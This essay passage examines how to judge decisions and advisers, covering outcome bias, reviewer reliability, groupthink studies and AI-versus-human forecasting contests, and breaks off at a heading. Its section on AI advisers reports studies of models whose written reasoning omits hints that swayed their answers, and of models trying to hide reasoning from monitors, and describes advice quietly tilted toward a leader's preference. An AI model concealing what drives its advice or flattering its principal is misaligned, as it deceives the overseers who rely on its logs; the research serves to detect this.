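*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports on a hospital committee that reviewed the same deaths twice. Its reliability was good on whether treatment had harmed the patient but only fair on whether the harm was preventable. Reviewers can find evidence of harm in a patient's record, but to judge preventability they have to estimate what would have happened under different care. Reviewers of a war or a merger can likewise agree on what happened and still disagree about what another choice would have brought.

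The usual measure of reliability for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases and not from differences between reviewers. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100 for preventability, and the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14. One reason is that 80% of the ratings were zero, which left few differences between cases to detect. Reliability would probably be higher for decisions that ranged from excellent to reckless.

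Averaging several reviewers raises reliability because their individual errors partly cancel. If a single reviewer has a reliability of r, the remaining 1 − r of the variation is error. Averaging k independent reviewers divides the error by k, so

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

| Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average of four | Reviewers needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
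| 0.2 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 |

A government would struggle to find sixteen qualified people who were cleared to read the secret files and had no part in the decision. It could instead try to make each reviewer more reliable. In the large English review of hospital deaths described in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors received a day's training, used a structured form and worked at hospitals with which they had no connection. If a death looked at all avoidable, they discussed it with an expert reviewer.

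Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Suppose a decision deserves 60 out of 100, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and knowing about a disaster lowers everyone's rating by 15 points. The average of sixteen reviewers will be close to 45, with a standard error of only 5, so it will look precise despite being about 15 points too low. Expert ratings in trials of AI assistance have the same weakness if the experts know how the decisions turned out.

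### When a result is fair evidence

The anaesthetists' reaction may have been partly reasonable. A case summary leaves out much of what the doctor saw and did, and a permanent injury could point to a mistake that the summary omits. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) examined when judging by results is justified. According to the abstract of Lipshitz's (1995) reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron criticised earlier research for failing to establish that judging by results was a bias.

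The argument can be made precise. Suppose 20% of officials who approve projects skip a safety check, and that projects fail 40% of the time without the check and 10% of the time with it. If an evaluator can't find out whether an official did the check, a failure raises the probability that the official skipped it to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

A success lowers it to 14%. But if a dated record shows that the official did the check, the failure shouldn't change the evaluator's mind about that.

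A single result is fair evidence about a decision when the decider knew or did something that the evaluator can't see and that affected the chance of success. A roulette bet meets neither condition. Both often hold when citizens judge a president who acted on secret intelligence, especially, as Baron and Hershey point out, when deciders have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. The result deserves less weight when the evaluator has better records, as when a president judges an adviser whose full reasoning is in a memo.

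Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must come from a bad decision. The objection applies to anyone who treats a failure as proof of a bad decision, but not to the calculation above, which only raises the probability from 20% to 50%. In practice, evaluators rarely know the numbers needed for such a calculation, and the experiments suggest that they give results too much weight even when no information is hidden from them.

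### Credit and blame for AI advisers

An AI adviser, like a human one, can get credit or blame because of luck. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and the other recommended how many to send on the attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

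Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss, blamed the wrong AI adviser, and revised choices that had little to do with the result. They made these mistakes after only seven decisions in seven minutes, whereas the results of a foreign policy can take years to appear.

Scores were also a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because the researchers used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. A player who judged the advisers by score alone could have preferred the worse ones. The sample was small and all the participants played video games, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officials. Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier research in which people tended to credit both the human and the AI for good results but blame only one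 of them for bad results, and not consistently the AI. A leader's opinion of an AI system after a crisis is therefore weak evidence of how good its advice was.

Organisations may also want to use language models as graders, since a model can read thousands of pages and rate them many times. These models learn from text written by people who knew how events turned out, so they may have outcome bias too. An evaluator could test for this directly using Caplan and colleagues' design, by giving the model pairs of decision files that differ only in the result and comparing the ratings.

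This test is easier to run on a model than on a person. Baron and Hershey's students remembered how they had rated the first version of a case, but a model can rate each version in a fresh session with no memory of the other. Famous decisions are harder to test, because a model asked to rate the plan for the Abbottabad raid will probably recognise it even if the file leaves out the ending. Averaging many ratings from the same model won't remove the bias, because the ratings would all share it.

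### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the result does very little. In Fischhoff's experiment, it reduced the error only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. In an experiment about auditors who had missed a fraud, a simple warning had only a weak effect. Instructions that stressed how serious the evaluation was, or why using the result was wrong, helped significantly more.

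Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had more success with raising awareness in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, which asked people to rate an offender's risk of committing another crime. Novices showed hindsight bias, and making them aware of the bias reduced it. Forensic professionals showed no significant bias, but the study had only 49 of them across three conditions, or about 16 in each if evenly divided. A study of that size would miss a bias of 0.6 standard deviations more often than it would find one, so it doesn't establish that experts are immune.

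Another remedy is to ask reviewers why things could have turned out differently. Fischhoff suggested that people who know the ending find it hard to imagine any other, and listing alternatives addresses this. It may not be enough for outcome bias. Baron and Hershey tested whether a good result draws attention to the arguments for a decision and a bad one to the arguments against it. They found this effect for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions, although both showed outcome bias. A reviewer who weighed every argument properly might therefore still mark down an unlucky decision. Making the decider's intentions more prominent before people give their ratings also seems to help. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias this way in 2016.

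Having reviewers rate a decision as soon as the leader makes it, before anyone knows the result, is safer than trying to correct for the result later. These ratings cannot contain outcome or hindsight bias, and the written record prevents anyone from misremembering them. If the same reviewers rate the decision again after the result, the change shows how much the result influenced them, provided they have learned nothing else about what the leader knew. However, the organisation has to collect ratings for every major decision, including the many that will never become controversial, and the reviewers may not yet have access to secret documents.

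Blinded review, which can take place later, means giving the decision file to people who don't know the result. If the purpose is to evaluate AI advice, they also shouldn't know whether the leader used AI. Reviewers may still be able to infer the result. Someone who assembles the file afterwards will tend to include the facts that now look important, as Fischhoff's students did with the British officers, so the organisation should freeze the file on the day of the decision. A request for review can also suggest that the decision went badly, since public inquiries, for example, seldom examine successes. The organisation can remove that clue by mixing in files from decisions that went well.

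Blinding reviewers to the result works best for decisions that few people have heard of, such as a company's choice of supplier or a ministry's rejected plan. It can't work for the invasion of a country, because every qualified reviewer will know how it went. For such well-known decisions, only ratings made before the result is known are certain to be free of its influence.

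## Whether a good decision procedure predicts good results

Reviewers who rate a decision before anyone knows its result have to judge how the leader reached it. Their ratings are useful only if better procedures tend to produce better decisions. Researchers have tested this by comparing the procedures behind past decisions with their results and by running experiments that change the procedure.

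### Two ways to score a memo

Decision analysts often use a list of six elements that grew out of the work of Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named decision analysis in the 1960s. Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer explain the list in *Decision Quality* (2016). A reviewer scores each element from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that further work would not be worthwhile.

Suppose a neighbouring country has walked out of border talks, and an adviser sends the foreign minister this memo:

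> Sanctions on the country's banks will very likely bring its government back to talks within six months. A source in its finance ministry reports alarm about its currency reserves. We should impose sanctions now, and our treasury is ready to act.

A reviewer might score it as follows.

| Element | What the memo does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable framing of the problem | Aims to restart the talks, without asking whether they could succeed | 50% |
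| Good alternatives | Considers only sanctions | 10% |
| Reliable information | Relies on one source of unknown quality | 30% |
| Clear values and trade-offs | Ignores the harm to trade and to civilians | 20% |
| Sound reasoning | Doesn't explain why alarm would lead to talks | 30% |
| Commitment to action | Confirms that the treasury is ready | 80% |

The elements average 37%, but Spetzler and colleagues compare them to links in a chain, so the decision is only as good as the weakest one, at 10%. An excellent forecast of what sanctions would do can't make up for failing to consider any other option.

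US intelligence agencies use a different instrument, which the government introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. It is Intelligence Community Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", under which analysts should:

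1. describe the quality of their sources
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
4. consider alternatives
5. address what matters to the reader
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain any change from earlier judgments
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual material where it helps.

The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the government page *IC Analytic Standards*.

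The sanctions memo meets some of these. It puts its main message first, and "very likely" is an approved term for a probability of 80% to 95%. But it doesn't explain where that probability comes from, how reliable the source is, or whether the government might ration imports and hold out instead. Nobody can check its accuracy for six months. Directive 203 also covers analysis, not recommendations, so a minister given a memo with full marks could still weigh the costs of sanctions badly.

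In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci (2018) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. *Better Together* tested the first assumption by having 15 people rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but the reliability of averages across raters was good to excellent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. They expected reports on real problems to be harder to rate. Outsiders also can't easily check how the agencies score their own reports, because the document that describes ODNI's rating scale does not appear to be public (van Gelder, 2019). Reliable ratings would not show that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments, which is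 the assumption that matters most for judging an adviser.

### Presidents in crises

The best-known tests of whether procedure matters began with the psychologist Irving Janis, who blamed several American foreign policy disasters on "groupthink", in which a close-knit group values agreement over a realistic look at its options. He and Leon Mann listed seven faults that result, as Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, describe:

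- considering too few alternatives
- considering too few objectives
- failing to re-examine the preferred choice
- failing to reconsider rejected alternatives
- searching poorly for information
- processing information in a biased way
- making no contingency plans.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for these faults in presidential decisions during 19 crises after the Second World War. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected US vital interests and international conflict. When presidents and their advisers committed more of the faults, the outcomes tended to be worse for US interests and more likely to increase conflict.

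Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the procedures from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Both the group's structure and the way it handled information were significantly related to the outcomes. Stress and time pressure mattered very little. This counts against one alternative explanation, that easy situations allow both careful procedures and good results.

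Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book extended the work to 39 cases. Fulton (2010), a former US diplomat who reviewed it, counts 37 explanatory variables, including seven psychological traits of the leader, and two outcomes. Testing every variable against both outcomes would take 74 tests, and almost four would, on average, be significant at the 5% level by chance even if none of the variables affected the outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow acknowledged that they had left out how the other side made its decisions, although an opponent's mistakes or skill can change the result however carefully a president decides.

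### How strong the link could be

Luck limits how well any procedure score can predict results. Suppose again that a sound option succeeds 70% of the time and a poor one 40%, and that half of all leaders choose each. The correlation between choosing the sound option and succeeding is

(0.7 − 0.4) × √(0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.30

on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even a reviewer who could measure decision quality perfectly would get no further than 0.30. If a procedure score had a correlation of 0.7 with decision quality, and procedure affected results only through the choice, its correlation with success would be about 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21. Researchers would need about 175 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

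With 19 crises, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. Luck keeps the correlation in this example below that level, so a study this small could not reliably detect it. Crises may depend less on luck than the example assumes, but a strong correlation in so few cases could also be partly due to chance, or to the researchers' knowledge of the results affecting how they scored the procedures.

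### Welch's critique

*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) re-examined one of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Welch argued that new evidence showed Herek and colleagues' sources to be incomplete, and he challenged both their conclusions and their criteria for a good procedure. They replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The dispute covered only one case, but it was the best documented of the 19, so if its sources were incomplete, the sources for the others were probably no better.

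The score for the missile crisis also depends on when the coder takes the decision to begin. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Clark McCauley divided it into two decisions. President Kennedy's group first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley thought involved groupthink. The group then carefully considered what form the response should take and chose a naval blockade. This second decision is Janis's model of one made without groupthink. A coder would score the two decisions differently but match both scores to the same outcome.

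A more general objection is that coders who know how a crisis ended may find the faults that fit the ending. Suppose procedure had no effect and half of a set of crises ended badly. If the number of faults coders find typically varies by one from crisis to crisis, finding one extra fault in each failure would create a correlation of about 0.45 between faults and failure. Esser reports that Herek and colleagues had procedures and outcomes scored independently, which prevents a coder's rating of the outcome from directly affecting the same coder's rating of the procedure. Independent scoring can't remove hindsight from the histories and memoirs that the coders read.

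Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) provide some evidence that coders can resist this bias. Their analysts, who didn't know the study's hypotheses, described the group dynamics in ten cases by sorting a set of statements. Their descriptions confirmed Janis's classification of his original cases. But the analysts found few signs of groupthink in President Ford's rescue of the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* or President Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, although both had disappointing results. If the analysts had found fault wherever a decision ended badly, they should have found groupthink in these two cases as well.

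A less systematic study of the Iran rescue had found all eight of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, so the coding method can change the conclusion. Esser describes stricter rules that Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin used to study a university's decision to build on a memorial site. They required at least two examples of each symptom, never counted an example twice, and excluded evidence from one source if another disputed it. Such rules make it harder to find groupthink everywhere, but researchers also need comparison cases. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) coded statements from the inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger and found that twice as many fitted groupthink as contradicted it. They acknowledged that other theories of bad decisions might explain the same statements, and they had no comparison group to test this.

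### Managers describing their own decisions

Companies make large decisions more often than presidents face crises, so studies of them can use bigger samples. *The case for behavioral strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010), an article for the consulting firm McKinsey, analysed managers' reports on 1,048 major decisions, such as acquisitions and new products. The managers reported how far they had applied 17 practices and rated the results for revenue, profitability, market share and productivity. Eight of the practices concerned analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned the process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

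Lovallo and Sibony concluded that process mattered six times as much as analysis. They attributed 53% of performance to process, 8% to analysis and 39% to the industry and company. These shares add up to 100%, with nothing left for luck, so they must be shares of the variation that the statistical model explained. Lovallo and Sibony don't say how much of the total variation that was.

The "six times" figure is also less impressive in terms of return on investment. Among the 673 decisions with data on returns, the quarter with the best process earned 6.9 percentage points more than the quarter with the worst. The equivalent gap for analysis was 5.3 points. The gaps are probably similar because good process and good analysis usually went together, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically.

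The managers knew how their decisions had turned out, and people who remember a success tend to remember a sensible process too. Lovallo and Sibony tried to reduce this "halo effect" by asking managers to list several decisions before choosing one, and by leaving questions about results until the end of the survey. This may have helped, but the managers still knew the results when they described the process.

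Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, used a stronger safeguard. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 company teams about a recent crisis, then compared some members' ratings of the procedure with other members' ratings of the performance. The correlation between procedural faults and performance was −0.28 when the same people rated both and −0.21 when different people did. Neither figure was statistically significant, but with only 30 teams, the second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.53 to +0.16. A correlation of about −0.21 is also what one would expect if procedure does matter but luck affects performance too.

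In one result that contradicted Janis, teams that felt invulnerable, unanimous and morally right performed better, with a correlation of 0.47. Confidence may help a team carry out a decision, but these teams were also reporting in hindsight, and success could have made them remember more unity than there was.

Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2014), in *Tell It Like It Is*, interviewed ten senior US officials whom experts had nominated as outstanding and ten picked at random. Both groups described procedures close to Janis's recommendations. The outstanding officials differed mainly in placing more value on decisiveness. The study could easily have missed a difference in procedure, because it had only ten people in each group and relied on their own accounts. But if most senior officials do follow Janis's recommendations, a checklist based on those recommendations will do little to identify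 the best officials.

### Experiments that change the procedure

An experiment can avoid the problem of hindsight by assigning people to different procedures and giving them problems with known answers. Kelman and colleagues describe a 1952 experiment by Norman Maier and Allen Solem. Among groups in which only one member had the right answer, 76% got it right if the leader encouraged everyone to speak, compared with 36% if the leader was inactive. Kelman and colleagues also cite a 2001 meta-analysis, mostly of laboratory studies, in which every procedural feature that should in theory improve decisions correlated positively with decision quality.

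This is stronger evidence than any of the crisis studies provide that procedure can cause better decisions. But these groups could recognise a right answer once someone said it, whereas a president whose advisers disagree about an invasion can hear all of them and still not know who is right.

More elaborate procedures don't necessarily help more. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach, analysts list all the plausible explanations, check each piece of evidence against every explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learnt the technique with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each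 analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that trained analysts did not follow all of the technique's steps. A reviewer who credits analysts for using the technique may therefore be rewarding a procedure that they only partly carried out and that might not have improved their judgment anyway.

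An organisation can also change the procedure indirectly, through what it holds advisers accountable for. Process accountability means advisers have to justify how they reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means they answer for whether it was right. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action when they expected to be judged on how they decided rather than on the result. The finding supported a common view among psychologists that outcome accountability makes people defensive.

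*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested that view over a longer period. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Forecasters under outcome accountability were more accurate than those under process accountability, and their lead grew over time. However, forecasters under process accountability shared knowledge in ways that helped others forecast better. Combining the two gave better accuracy than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

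Strategic advisers don't get the regular results that these forecasters could learn from, and they have a strong reason to avoid blame. It makes sense to combine process accountability for their recommendations with outcome accountability for the smaller predictions behind them. The adviser who wrote the sanctions memo could predict how far the neighbour's reserves will fall by a certain date, and be held accountable for the accuracy of that prediction.

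### When the adviser is an AI

Organisations can log every word an AI system writes before making a recommendation, which they can't do with a human adviser's thoughts. Such a log is good evidence of the system's decision procedure only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left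 the hint out was longer on average, so length is not a reliable sign of openness for reviewers.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two. Models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model therefore looked unreliable on the hint test and almost perfect on this one. Swapping the questions can catch only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it can miss influences that hints reveal.

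Written reasoning seems more informative on harder problems. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they couldn't solve the task without writing out the steps. An AI system giving strategic advice may need to write out the steps of a complicated calculation, but it could lean towards the option a leader already prefers without writing anything about it.

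An evaluator can test whether the log omits something that changed the system's advice. As with outcome bias, the test is to run the system many times on two versions of the file that differ in one detail. Suppose it recommends a raid in 40 of 100 runs, and in 70 of 100 when the file mentions that the president favours one. If the logged reasoning never refers to the president's preference, the log is incomplete. Directive 203 prohibits human analysts from letting a preference for a policy influence their judgments.

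Procedure scores have another weakness when an AI system writes the text. A language model could easily add two alternatives, a paragraph on sources and a list of risks to the sanctions memo without reconsidering the recommendation. The memo would then score higher on both instruments with the same advice. Expert ratings in trials of AI-assisted strategies can mislead for the same reason.

Suppose 80% of careful advisers and 30% of careless ones write memos that pass a review. If half of all advisers are careful, a pass raises the probability that an adviser is careful to 73%. If AI help raises the pass rates to 95% and 75%, a pass raises that probability to only 56%. Reviewers can recover some of the lost information by checking things that don't depend on how well the memo is written. They can open the sources to see whether they support the claims, or ask the adviser what evidence would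 reverse the recommendation. If the adviser is an AI system, they can then add that evidence to the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

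## Forecasting tournaments as a measure of judgment

Forecasting has become the usual proxy task for strategic judgment, mainly because anyone can check a probability against what happens, whereas a well-written memo can hide careless reasoning. A foreign minister may decide on sanctions once in a term, but an adviser can forecast a hundred events a year, and an organiser can put the same questions to many people and AI systems at once.

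Tournament questions need precise wording. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the neighbouring government return to talks by June?" fails unless it includes a definition of "talks".

### Scores that reward honesty

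The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability p but states f, their expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when f = p. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the rule used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

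A proper score penalises advisers who adjust their estimates to avoid blame. A prize for first place weakens the incentive to be honest, because exaggerating raises the chance of an unusually good score as well as an unusually bad one.

### What Tetlock found about experts

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts of events one, three and five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and the economy, they also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Tetlock and colleagues say that reviewers often exaggerated this result, which did not show that the experts were guessing.

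Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. The project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". According to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. Luck alone can't explain this persistence, because only 2% of them would have stayed if luck had decided the ranking. Some of the persistence may be due to the project putting superforecasters in teams together.

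Tetlock also asked a few dozen people in 1988, and again in 1997, for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he and his colleagues scored in 2022. On which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, specialists did better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others. They also beat a formula that was given the number of countries that would do so, but not which ones. On questions about changing borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because expertise helped on only one of these two slow-moving subjects, a good record in one field is uncertain evidence about advice in another.

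The nuclear result is also weaker than it looks. The significance test compared 126 pairs of scores, but these came from 42 questions, each asked for three overlapping periods. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, so the effective sample is much smaller than 126. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, and found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

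### AI forecasters catch up

ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions are "dataset questions" about figures such as share prices, and half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and it was the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

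People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won a Cup for the first time.

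A single win is weak evidence of forecasting skill because with only about fifty questions, as in Bosse's simulations, luck can easily put a less accurate forecaster ahead. De Neufville (2026) likens Cup results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, although he works with Preseen and thinks AI is now close to top human performance.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. He treats conditional forecasts as an open problem.

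### "No detectable gap" and "equal"

Metaculus runs a stricter contest in which ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answer the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots based on their results on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts and compares the two teams. In the scores below, a negative number means the Pros did better. Most of the intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

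| Contest | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

On a yes-or-no question, a point is roughly a 1% relative difference in the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. A six-point lead is like giving a 53% probability instead of 50% to an event that then occurs.

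*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, with p = 0.935. The interval in the last row follows from these two numbers. A p-value of 0.935 means that the lead was about 0.08 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.26/0.08, or about 3.2 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the lead.

The result p = 0.935 means that if the two teams were equal, there would be a 93.5% chance of seeing a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equal. A small or noisy contest can easily produce a p-value this high when one side is better. If the Pros were three points better, a contest this noisy would show a significant difference only about 15% of the time.

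It is more useful to interpret the summer result with Bayes' rule. The result is only 1.4 times as likely if the two sides are exactly equal as it is if the Pros lead by three points, but about 100 times as likely as it is if they lead by ten. The contest is therefore good evidence that the Pros no longer have a lead like the one they had in 2025, but almost no evidence about whether they have a small one.

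To show that the teams are equal for practical purposes, the organisers would have to decide beforehand on the largest gap that doesn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were two points either way and the teams really were equal, the organisers would need about 27 times as many questions to have an 80% chance of succeeding.

The bots' progress is much easier to establish than equality. Their average score rose by almost 19 points, or about four standard errors, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, though the questions differed between the two periods.

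The comparison between bots and Pros also depends on which forecasters Metaculus includes. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. According to Metaculus, the Pro team outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

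### Detecting small differences between AI systems

Researchers can measure differences among AI systems far more precisely, because they can give every system the same past questions. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues introduced Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of December. Each system searches a frozen archive of about 15 million documents and forecasts as if it were still October.

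Liptay and colleagues report that the test can detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score. That is the expected gap between a forecaster who knows the true probability and one who is always 6.3 percentage points away from it. The test is more precise when two forecasters are similar, because they are lucky and unlucky on the same questions. The best system in the study and the average of four AI agents differed by 0.007, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.011. Comparisons between less similar systems had wider intervals.

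They also separated research from judgment. In one test each system did its own research, and in another all of them read the same summaries and could not search further. The table shows the systems' Brier scores, where lower is better.

| AI system | With its own research | With the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
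| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus led only when it could look for evidence itself, so its advantage came from research. Gemini was the best at judging summaries of evidence that someone else had collected, and that ability should matter more to a president who hands an AI system a secret file. But the wording of the instructions matters as much as the choice of system. Adding forecasting tips to the prompt improved Gemini's score on the same summaries from 0.141 to 0.129.

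Expert forecasters then examined 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Opus often misjudged leaders' incentives or whether they would do what they said. It gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian university union would call a long national strike, relying heavily on the union president's threat that there would be "no going back". A more accurate system gave 30%, because talks were progressing and the union usually gave the government a grace period. No such strike took place. The researchers chose some of the cases because the more accurate system had done well on them, which shows that a better forecast was possible. But they chose all the cases by their results, so the 24 errors don't show how often Opus reasons badly when its forecast turns out to be right.

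Bench to the Future 2 can rank AI systems, but it can't show whether they forecast as well as the Pros, because people can't forget what has happened since October 2025.

### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity on ForecastBench. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the contest compares constantly improving machines with human forecasts made once, in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although working in teams makes them more accurate. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16.

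The AI systems and the superforecasters have also answered different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

The Metaculus contests avoid this problem, because the Pros and the bots forecast the same events at the same time. In July Good Judgment cited them as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin". Metaculus has since published the spring and summer results, with leads of 1.25 and 0.26 points. The old baseline is a fault in ForecastBench, but replacing it probably won't restore a large human lead on questions like these. Good Judgment would prefer a test with questions from real decision-makers, longer horizons and forecasts that people can revise as news arrives.

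### Copied market prices

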